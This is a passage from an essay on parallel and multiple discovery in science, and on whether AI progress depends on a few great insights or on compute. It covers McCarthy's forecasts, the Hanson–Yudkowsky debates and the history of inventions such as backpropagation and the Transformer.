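Watson and Crick replaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's structure. Alan Turing, however, used methods related to Kurt Gödel's to answer a different question, and did not replace Gödel's theorems, which are still true and important. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, replaced the older design in most work on language, yet it scores close to zero.

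For their main test, the authors took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They grouped papers that had the same most cited reference and treated each group as a multiple. A few groups were far larger than the Poisson distribution allows. The authors concluded that Merton was wrong about the mathematics but right that discoveries are inevitable.

Two papers that displace the same reference may have made different discoveries. The evidence offered for treating them as the same discovery is that a disruptive paper and its most cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for labels picked at random. But most papers, disruptive or not, mainly cite work in their own field, so a random pair is a poor comparison. The labels are also as broad as "Molecular Biology", and two molecular biologists can easily improve on the same paper in unrelated ways.

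Even when two papers report the same discovery, a shared citation doesn't show that they made it independently. According to the title of the study's main graph, multiple discoveries "are not independent". One of the study's leading examples is that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix in 1953. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements without her knowledge, and she had seen their model before her paper was published beside theirs. Before she heard about the model, she had drafted a paper with two chains, though she had not worked out how the chains pair. This is good evidence that the discovery would have been delayed only briefly without Watson and Crick, but it comes from Franklin's drafts, not from a shared citation. Alonzo Church and Turing, the study's other example, are a much better case of independent discovery.

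The large groups also have a simpler explanation than inevitability, which is that a few famous papers attract so many citations that they are the most cited reference of many later papers, including many that have nothing else in common. The paper also used a language model to check for real multiples, and its graph shows 624. If these came from the 12,564 papers and averaged three papers each, which is only a guess, about 15% of the disruptive papers would belong to a multiple.

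A count of this kind cannot show that breakthroughs are inevitable, because the sample includes only breakthroughs that somebody made. The sample leaves out any discovery that was possible in 1950 but that nobody has made yet. The older lists of multiples have the same limit.

### Twins that cite each other

The disruption index also has a technical flaw that particularly affects multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, imagine two papers that report the same breakthrough. If every later researcher cites both papers and nothing older, each paper has the maximum score of 1. But if one of the two had cited the other, every later researcher would count as citing both the citing paper and one of its references, and the citing paper's score would drop to −1.

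Citations between papers on the same discovery can lower their scores. In November 1974 teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in papers that cited each other. The papers score −0.11 and −0.64, but would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without those citations. In 1964 Peter Higgs proposed an explanation of why particles have mass and cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had just published much the same idea. His paper scores −0.27, but would have scored 0.28 without that citation. Theirs scores 0.15. All four scores are below the cut-off of 0.2 in *Is Science Inevitable?*, so its method would probably miss two of the best-known multiples in modern physics.

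Kim and colleagues built a different measure. They trained a model to place every paper in an abstract space, with papers close together if later researchers use them in similar ways. In the journals of the American Physical Society, they found 18,417 pairs of papers that came out in the same year and lay closest to each other. They checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and classed 64 (80%) as simultaneous discoveries.

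Only 34 of the 64 had an independent counterpart. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, which doesn't show whether anyone else would have made it. The relevant proportion for the parallel-discovery account is therefore 34 out of 80, or about 43%. In one of the 34 cases, two groups used ultracold atoms in 2013 to imitate electrons in a very strong magnetic field. The group that included Wolfgang Ketterle added a note to its paper saying it had recently become aware of similar work by Immanuel Bloch's group.

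If the same proportion held for all the candidate pairs, nearly 5% of the 332,518 physics papers in the analysis would have an independent twin from the same year. This estimate is very rough because the 80 papers were among the most cited, and important problems probably attract more competition than ordinary ones. The search also missed twins that appeared a year later and teams that stopped work when another team finished first. Still, the estimate suggests that a published twin is fairly unusual for a physics paper, even though twins are common among the best-known discoveries.

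A note in a paper that the work was done independently still rests only on the authors' word. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) tries to test independence with citations. It concerns the mathematics of systems near a tipping point, such as a magnet about to lose its magnetism, which researchers in several fields seem to have worked out separately. The study examines the 28,591 papers that cite 15 important papers from six fields. The share of citations from one field to another was 15 to 20 percentage points lower than if researchers had cited all the fields at random.

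This fits independent discovery, but researchers mostly cite their own field anyway because of what its journals publish and who reviews their papers. They may also learn an idea in a lecture or conversation and never cite its source. In at least one case that looked like rediscovery, the physicist Cristopher Moore knowingly applied methods from statistical physics to a problem in computer science.

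## Forecasts that AI needs a few great insights, 1972 to 2021

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, thought it would not reach human level without at least one great discovery. In December 1972 he drafted notes to justify further funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wrote that nobody could give a definite date for human-level AI because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems, but he thought it clear that "some major stroke of genius is required and possibly more than one". Human-level AI might follow within a few years, or it might take many further discoveries. He estimated only that it would take between five and five hundred years.

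Claude Shannon had made a similar suggestion in 1961, at a panel discussion that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of early AI forecasts. Shannon thought that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a new kind of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single component has an easily described job. This is a fair description of today's neural networks. He thought that designing such a computer might take "very penetrating insights".

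Others were more willing to give dates. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would cause an explosion in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% within 50.

### How many Einsteins

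McCarthy later estimated how much genius AI would need. The earliest version that Muehlhauser traced is in a 1977 article, where McCarthy asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

A longer version of McCarthy's remark adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates this version to 1978 but gives no source. Markoff's (2011) New York Times obituary of McCarthy gives the figures as 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources. In *The State of the Art*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) reports that McCarthy also told him that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein". McCarthy thought it more likely that AI would be a slow science like genetics, which took about a century to get from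 Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA.

McCarthy evidently made a joke of this kind, probably more than once, but the mention of Maxwells and Faradays is poorly sourced. The range of five to 500 years is much better sourced. It appears in the 1972 note, the 1977 article and McCarthy's later slides, and *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) gives it as his answer to a question he heard often. Muehlhauser had found no example before 1977, but the note shows that McCarthy held this view at least five years earlier.

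McCarthy was serious about the order in his joke. He thought a large budget would achieve little until somebody had the right ideas. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and AI companies have now spent many times that. If the Einsteins had still been missing, a strict reading of McCarthy would suggest far worse results than these companies have had. His defenders can argue that the Einsteins did come first and the money only scaled up what they had found, while his critics can argue that the money paid for thousands of able researchers who together found the missing ideas.

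### Why a missing insight has no date

McCarthy's range follows naturally from his view, though it sounds like a refusal to answer. Suppose that AI lacks one insight, that the field has the same chance of finding it each year, and that the average wait is 100 years. The waiting-time model then gives about a 94% chance that the wait will last between five and 500 years.

If AI instead needs 100 small improvements one after another, each with an average wait of one year, the average total is still 100 years, but short and long waits mostly cancel out. In general, if progress takes k steps with equal average waits, the typical error in a forecast of the total is the average total divided by √k. The typical error is therefore 100 years for one step and ten years for 100 steps.

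| Steps needed | Average wait for each | 5% chance of finishing before | 5% chance of finishing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 5 years | 300 years |
| 4 | 25 years | 34 years | 194 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 84 years | 117 years |

These illustrative calculations make the problem look easier than it was, because they assume that the forecaster knows the number of steps and the average wait for each. McCarthy's point was that nobody did. The forecast based on many small steps can also be badly wrong if every step is twice as hard as expected.

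If the rate of discovery is constant, the expected remaining wait also doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. After fifty years without the single insight, the expected wait is still another 100 years. So McCarthy was consistent when he gave the same range decades apart.

McCarthy also thought a simple idea might take centuries to find because people are poor at observing their own thinking. In the recorded talk *AI will be simple*, he imagined that AI takes 200 years and that someone then writes the textbook. The hardest part to write would be explaining why people had not thought of it 200 years earlier. He said that Leibniz invented binary numbers, but George Boole invented the simplest system of formal logic only about 150 years later, and Boole did not invent the next one.

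McCarthy's forecast has not been proved wrong, but only the arrival of human-level AI by 1977 could have disproved it before 2472. It was still more accurate than the 1972 survey, in which nearly six in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2022. McCarthy was less successful in guessing which approach would work. He spent much of his career trying to express common sense in formal logic, whereas today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of text and other data.

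### A few deep insights or many small ones

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias, in an exchange later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap by one AI system to abilities far beyond everyone else's. Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that a few deep insights into the design of minds would matter most, and that a small team that had them could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. One of his reasons was that a modest change in brain design had apparently made an enormous difference in human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have science.

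The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to arrive more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates his view with the path from gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which each invention gave many people the means to make others. After debating Yudkowsky again in person, Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, gave several reasons to think that powerful insights into design are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and most AI researchers spend their time collecting and applying small insights. A few work on the overall design of minds, but their interest doesn't show that such work brings large gains.

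Hanson also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that science needed enough people communicating with one another, and that people had probably tried something like it many times on too small a scale. Science began without any change in the human brain. If he is right, the difference between humans and other apes may owe more to the size and connections of human groups than to the design of the individual mind.

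Hanson's evidence about small innovations is less decisive than it looks, because adding up the value of each innovation gives the first one too little credit. Thousands of improvements to the steam engine may have been worth more in total than the first engine, but none would have been possible without it. Allport had made much the same criticism of Ogburn.

Neither position settles whether particular people are indispensable. A dozen groups may be about to have the same deep insight. If progress consists of a thousand small improvements, one researcher could still make a third of them, much as Kelvin might have done in physics. Individuals are replaceable on Hanson's view only because he also expected many different people to make the improvements.

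In a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano assessed whose predictions had held up better. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly been closer on how soon powerful AI would come and how general its design would be, and Hanson on the importance of compute and of large investments by companies that sell their products to the world. Another commenter thought compute had mattered far more than Yudkowsky's picture of AI had led people to expect.

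This verdict still seems fair in late 2026. Companies use similar neural networks for language, images and computer code, whereas Hanson had expected a large stock of separately built knowledge and tools to be important. But the companies that train these networks employ thousands of people and need huge data centres, unlike the small team with the right theory that Yudkowsky thought could win.

Both men could also cite some of the same events as support. In 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a top professional to playing far better than any human, and Yudkowsky pointed out that this came through a better and simpler design. Christiano replied in his 2023 comment that game-playing programs had so far been an exception. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4,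 OpenAI's language models of 2020 and 2023, is just as ambiguous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed it to a great many small advances, which fits Hanson's view, but those advances all refined one simple design, the Transformer.

### Measuring lumpiness with citations

In 2019 and 2020 Hanson argued from citation data that machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, does not advance in larger steps than other fields. If it did, he reasoned, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations.

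Fields differ in how many references their papers contain, so raw citation counts can't be compared across fields. Researchers usually divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, then compare how unevenly the results are spread. In 2008 Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano did this for a range of sciences and found that nearly the same curve fitted all of them. The curve was lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve, in this case with a variance of about 1.3. On that curve the most cited 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations, and the top 10% receive about 44%. Hanson claimed that machine learning has much the same pattern, so there is no special reason to expect its progress to depend on a few huge discoveries.

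The weakness of this method is that citations measure how many later authors mention a paper, not how much it improved anything. Two fields could have identical citation curves even if the most cited paper in one made its methods 2% better and the most cited paper in the other made them 100 times better. The method also misses anything that companies don't publish, which by 2026 includes many of the techniques behind the leading models. And even if all fields share a common distribution, AI could still need a discovery on the scale of general relativity, since every field may occasionally have one.

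A more direct approach measures how much compute each new method saves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual innovations in small models and added others from published work, but together these explained less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from one change, the switch from an older design to the Transformer, because the Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger.

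That makes progress look much more dependent on a few big advances than citations suggest. But the Transformer's advantage was modest at the scale where researchers first tested it and became enormous only after companies paid for much larger models. People can therefore attribute the same 22,000-fold gain to a single great insight or to more compute.

### Sutton's case for compute

The computer scientist Rich Sutton is the best-known advocate of the second description. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation eventually work best, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys nearly three times as much after three years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A researcher with a three-year project can easily ignore this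 and try to improve a program by building in human knowledge of the problem. Over a longer period, programs that benefit from extra computation overtake such programs.

Sutton gives the example of chess, where the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. Most researchers in computer chess had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls that they were not good losers, and said that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy. He also thought that the contents of our minds are too complicated for researchers to write down, so they should build only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

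If Sutton is right, much of the ingenuity that went into AI did not matter in the long run. His argument also implies that several groups may make the same discovery at about the same time, because a method that is hopeless on one decade's computers may work on the next decade's, when every well-funded group can try it. One person's absence then causes less delay, as in the waiting-time model with a climbing rate. Forecasting also becomes easier, because people can extrapolate the price of computation but not the arrival of great insights. McCarthy disagreed. In his slides he asked whether AI had its own Moore's law, the steady doubling that chip makers had achieved, and answered "No."

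But somebody still has to invent the general methods, and some of these methods use extra computation much better than others, as the comparison between the Transformer and its predecessor shows. Sutton's examples are good evidence against the kind of ingenuity that puts human knowledge into a program by hand, but much weaker evidence against the kind that finds a better way to learn. He also chose cases in which the general method had already won, so they don't show how many other general methods failed even with plenty of computation.

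Since 2019, many researchers have come to regard large language models as the clearest confirmation of Sutton's argument for relying on compute, because companies have improved these models largely by training them with more of it. Sutton disagrees, and thinks the leading method of the 2020s is the wrong one. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that such models learn by imitating what people have written, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

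### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts instead asked how often any technology improves suddenly. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In 2007, for instance, the best chess programs improved by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at once. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare on measures that people care about, and the group had verified only about five by then. In a fuller count in 2020, it listed ten events that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

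The group then considered several reasons why AI might be an exception. The one closest to McCarthy's view is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm. People tend to discover simple things in a few steps, and if those things are also very valuable, each step could be a huge advance. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple and valuable things, yet large jumps are rare. The argument would need a reason to think intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions.

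Forecasts also depend on whether someone has already found the simple algorithm. If nobody has, AI could improve suddenly when somebody does. If current methods already contain it, further progress may mainly require larger computers, and would usually be steadier. In 2018, two people who both believed in a simple algorithm could therefore make opposite forecasts if one thought AI still lacked the key idea and the other thought it already had it.

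AI's progress since then has mostly been fast but not sudden, with each new model somewhat better than the last on most tests. This fits the group's view, although a particular skill can improve suddenly while the average rises steadily, and a jump may still come.

More importantly for the dispute over great researchers, a sudden advance does not imply that any one person was indispensable. The atomic bomb produced one of the largest jumps in the 2020 count, equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in explosive power per kilogram. But thousands of people built it, and scientists in several countries saw that it might be possible soon after nuclear fission was discovered.

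### Secrets or open questions

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Christiano expected rapid progress but no sudden leap by one group. He argued that if an idea would make AI much more valuable, many people have a reason to look for it, and someone will usually find a clumsy version before anyone finds a good one. Yudkowsky thought that important ideas are often secrets that most of the field misses and only a few people see, even when large sums of money are at stake.

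Their underlying disagreement was about Merton's second condition, that enough investigators have turned to the problem. Christiano's argument is strong when the reward is obvious and many groups can afford to compete, and it was already more plausible for AI in 2021 than in 2008. It has become more plausible since, as AI is now one of the most crowded and best-funded fields. But additional researchers help less if they all take the same approach. In the 1860s, many people were crossing plants, but hardly any counted the offspring as Mendel did.

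The history of language models partly supports each man. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, when much richer companies could have done so but had not, which suggests that its researchers knew or believed something that others did not. Yet several rivals had comparable models within about two years. Those rivals had seen that the approach worked, so, like Galileo when he built his telescope, they were not making an independent discovery. Such an insight may give its owner a lead of a year or two, but it is hard to keep secret once the results are public.

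In a 2023 talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs as large as the Transformer. If none is needed, developers would get there through ever larger training runs, which need data centres that governments can see. But if one is needed, a small group might find it first and apply it to systems that already know far more and work far faster than any person. People who share Christiano's view reply that the first version of a new idea usually works badly, and that companies test it on small models before they risk an expensive training run, so even a breakthrough tends to take effect gradually.

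The two men did find one prediction they disagreed on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had reached that standard by solving five of the six problems.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but not by much. If he thought the result was twice as likely as Christiano did, someone who had been evenly split between them should now give him about a two-in-three chance of being right. Christiano had given a model only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither model solved it. The prediction was about the speed of progress, not who would be responsible for it. The result looks better for Christiano on the second question, because two rival companies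 reached exactly the same score and announced it within days of each other.

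## Parallel discovery in machine learning, 1970 to 2026

The inventions behind modern AI are a better test of parallel discovery than two companies reaching the same olympiad score within days of each other, because both companies were preparing for a contest whose date they knew. Nobody scheduled the inventions, and the published papers usually show what each inventor had read.

### Backpropagation on two weights

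Nearly every modern AI system learns by backpropagation. A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error in the output, so that a computer can adjust the weights to reduce the error.

The smallest useful example has two weights in a row. The network multiplies the input x by the weight w₁ to get a hidden value h, then multiplies h by the weight w₂ to get the output y. If x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, then h = 1 and y = 3. Suppose the right answer is 1. A common measure of the error is half the squared difference, E = ½(y − 1)², which is 2 here.

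The method starts at the output and works backwards, finding how fast E rises as each quantity rises:

- For y, the rate is y − 1, or 2.
- For w₂, it is the rate for y times h: 2 × 1 = 2.
- For h, it is the rate for y times w₂: 2 × 3 = 6.
- For w₁, it is the rate for h times x: 6 × 2 = 12.

Multiplying rates in this way is the chain rule, which goes back to Leibniz. A small change in w₁ affects the error six times as much as the same change in w₂, so w₁ should move further. Subtracting a hundredth of each rate gives w₁ = 0.38 and w₂ = 2.98. The output falls from 3 to about 2.26, and E falls from 2 to 0.8. Training repeats this step many times on many examples. Real networks also apply a simple curve to the values in each layer, which adds another factor to the product.

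Working backwards saves a lot of calculation because every weight that feeds into h can reuse the 6. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network would take a million runs for a million weights. Backpropagation finds all million rates in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as one forward run, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).

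### Who found it, and who noticed

Control engineers already used the same reasoning in the early 1960s to adjust processes with many stages, such as flight paths. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, described the efficient general method in his thesis and included computer code. He was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations, and he didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis and applied the method to them in 1981. That is the earliest such application known to Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces this history. Schmidhuber has long campaigned for more credit for neglected early work, but these publication dates are easy to check.

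David Parker described backpropagation in a 1985 report, and Yann LeCun, then a student in Paris, published a version in French the same year. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made it famous. The textbook *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) calls the invention simultaneous, which is fair for the work of 1985 and 1986 but not for a list of inventors that starts in 1970.

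There is fairly good evidence that researchers discovered backpropagation independently. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery, and that Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it. Hinton had nothing to gain by crediting others, but he confirmed in a 2018 interview that many people had invented the method before his own paper, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

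No single researcher was indispensable to backpropagation. Without Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, researchers would still have had Parker's and LeCun's versions from 1985. The 1986 paper mattered because it showed in experiments that a network's hidden layers could learn useful descriptions of the data by themselves. Without it, the method might have come into general use a few years later, though that is a guess.

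Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the 1986 paper. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that single-layer networks can't learn some very simple rules, such as answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can learn that rule, but researchers lacked a good way to train them, and many left the subject. Linnainmaa had the missing method a year later, in a different field. As with Mendel's laws, the knowledge existed, but too few people were working on the problem it would solve.

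After 1986, a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at recognising handwritten digits, and Hinton recalled that the machine-learning community then lost interest in backpropagation. Backpropagation had its great success after 2010, when computers were fast enough to train much larger networks.

### Four later inventions

Later inventions in machine learning followed one another much faster, mostly because researchers began posting papers online before peer review. Long gaps are therefore rarer, but it is also harder to establish that inventions were independent.

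| Invention | First group | Next group | Gap | What the next group knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning image networks on graphics chips | Cireşan's group, 2011 | AlexNet, 2012 | About a year | It cited the earlier work |
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling, December 2013 | Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, January 2014 | Four weeks | Nothing, by both groups' accounts |
| Very deep networks with shortcuts | Highway networks, May 2015 | Residual networks, December 2015 | Seven months | It cited the earlier work but called it concurrent |
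| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | Four months | That it worked, but not the full method |

Graphics chips, built for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland used them to train image networks 10 to 60 times faster than on ordinary processors, and won a contest for recognising traffic signs. The next year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered their network, AlexNet, in a much larger contest with 1.2 million training photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

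AlexNet was not an independent discovery that deep networks could win image-recognition contests, since Krizhevsky and his coauthors knew of Cireşan's results. But Krizhevsky had written his own software for graphics chips, and other groups had run networks on them as early as 2006. Without AlexNet, someone else would probably have won the ImageNet contest with a similar network within a year or two. The contest may have been harder to replace, because it depended on a huge collection of labelled photographs that few researchers had thought worth making.

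The variational autoencoder is the clearest case of parallel discovery among the four. This network learns to compress data into a few random numbers and then generate similar data from them. Backpropagation can't pass through an ordinary random draw, because the draw has no defined rate of change. Both groups solved this by writing the random number as z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a fixed bell curve and the network controls only μ and σ. A change in μ then changes z at a rate of 1, and a change in σ changes it at a rate of ε, so backpropagation can work. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling later described the other group's work as independent of theirs. The papers appeared four weeks apart, so neither group could have learned much from the other's paper before doing its own work.

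Highway and residual networks solved another problem with long chains. If each of 50 layers multiplies the error signal by 0.9, only about 0.5% of it reaches the first layer, which then hardly learns. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber let each layer pass on a mixture of its input and its result, in proportions the network learned. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft added the input x to the result F(x), which gives the error signal a path around each layer. With this change, they trained a network with 152 layers. Their version was simpler and became standard.

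The residual-network paper calls the highway work concurrent, which is plausible because experiments of this size take months. But the highway paper had been public for seven months when the residual-network paper appeared, and nobody outside the Microsoft group can say how much of the residual network's design came after the highway paper. The case is good evidence that the absence of either group would have caused only a short delay, but weaker evidence that the two groups worked independently.

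Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. When OpenAI released the first one, it said the model improved with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with more time to work on each answer. It did not publish the method. Four months later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released R1 and Kimi k1.5 within days of each other, with reports on how they had trained them. Both companies had found that they could train the models mostly by rewarding correct final answers, without a search procedure or a second model to grade each step.

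These two companies therefore worked out much of the method separately, but only after OpenAI had shown that it was worth looking for. However, DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it might well have built a reasoning model without knowing about o1. OpenAI's lead was longer than four months, since reporters described an early version of its research in November 2023.

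### The Transformer as a single large step

The Transformer is the strongest candidate in recent AI for an advance that came in one large step. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017 as a method for translation. The leading design until then, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), read a text one word at a time and carried a summary forward. It had to process each word before starting the next, so extra chips could not speed it up much. It also tended to lose details from much earlier in the text.

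The Transformer processes all the words at once during training. For each word, an operation called attention scores how relevant the other words are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information those words carry. In "the cup fell off the table because it was wet", a trained network might give "table" a high weight when it processes "it". The network repeats attention in many layers, with several sets of scores in each.

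Most of the transformer's parts already existed. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a translation network in 2014, and in 2016 at least two groups let the words of one text attend to each other. The shortcuts around each layer came from residual networks, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range, dated from 2016. The new step was to remove word-by-word reading and rely on attention. This worked better than most researchers would have guessed, and it required several other design choices, such as how to mark word order.

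The Transformer's nearest rival appeared a month before it, in May 2017, when Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation network that also processed all the words of a text together. It used convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours, along with some attention. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, several of these networks combined scored 26.4, while a single large Transformer scored 28.4. Facebook's researchers also wanted to replace word-by-word reading, and their design might have developed further if the Transformer had not overtaken it immediately.

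Researchers might also have got further with LSTMs than they did. In December 2017, a team at Baidu reported that the error of LSTM language models fell predictably as they trained on more data. Somebody could have built large language models on that design, but each one would have cost much more than a Transformer. In 1991, Schmidhuber had even published a distant ancestor of the Transformer, a network in which one part rapidly rewrote the weights of another. Thirty years later, he and two colleagues showed that this design is mathematically equivalent to a simplified Transformer. As with Mendel, we learn little from who was first, since the 1991 paper did not lead anyone to build GPT-3.

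No independent invention of the Transformer is known, so it counts as a singleton. But its design was public within weeks of the first good results, and after that nobody could discover it independently. Without its inventors, a delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess, because most of the parts were less than three years old and a rival team was one month away from a similar goal. The inventors were skilled, and they tried something that others had passed over, but the evidence for a delay of decades is much weaker than for general relativity.

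### Dividing up the gains

Researchers have also tried to divide the gains from better methods among individual inventions. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which means the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. They attributed an about 60-fold gain to the switch to the Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues, who could explain less than a 100-fold gain from small experiments and published estimates together, tried to account for the rest by training LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. To reach a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and for a harder one it needed 29 times as much. By extending these curves to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was far less than the largest models used, they estimated a total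 gain of about 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The correction in the second row came in 2022, when a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow together. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. That advice was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small, so any laboratory with enough compute could probably have found the mistake.

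By this account, algorithmic progress in language models was very lumpy up to 2023, with one change responsible for nearly three-quarters of it. Ho and colleagues' figures put the Transformer's share lower, at about 41% on the same logarithmic scale, but that is still probably far more than any other single change contributed.

The estimate of 352 relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the estimate a great deal. Few people have tried to make LSTMs work at large scale since 2017, so a well-tuned one might do better than these curves suggest. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% either way and found that the Transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain.

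Their total also falls short of the 22,000 they set out to explain by a factor of about 6.5. Part of the gap may come from better training data, which they did not test, or from many small improvements they missed. If so, progress was less concentrated in a few large advances than the table suggests. There may also be no real gap, because another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that 22,000 is about ten times too high.

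The compute behind notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, or about 280 over four years, which is a little less than the gain of 352. A developer with a typical budget who still used LSTMs in 2023 would therefore have been roughly four years behind. That is a rough estimate of the loss if nobody had ever found the Transformer or anything as good. The loss would have been larger if companies had been unwilling to spend as much on a less efficient design, or if LSTMs had taken too long to train. But if a replacement had turned up in 2019, most of the loss would have been temporary.

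The smaller improvements also seem to overlap. Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Several of the changes apparently fixed the same weaknesses. If one had never been invented, the others would have provided part of its benefit, which makes its inventor easier to replace.

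Small improvements can still add up to a large one. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the time about 15-fold with 21 separate changes, an average speedup of about 14% each. This looks like the progress Hanson expected. But the contest began in 2024 with a Transformer, so it could only measure progress made after that large step.

The algorithm chosen for comparison can even determine whether there is any progress to explain. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models with the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage increases with size, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Rapid measured progress in algorithms may therefore come from one old discovery that becomes more useful as companies buy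 more chips.

An idea whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, and only a few companies can afford a large one. A brilliant outsider might therefore have the right idea and be unable to tell. The number of people close to such a discovery then depends on how many have access to enough compute, which qualifies both the exceptional-individual and parallel-discovery accounts. This point differs somewhat from Sutton's argument that compute matters more than ingenuity.

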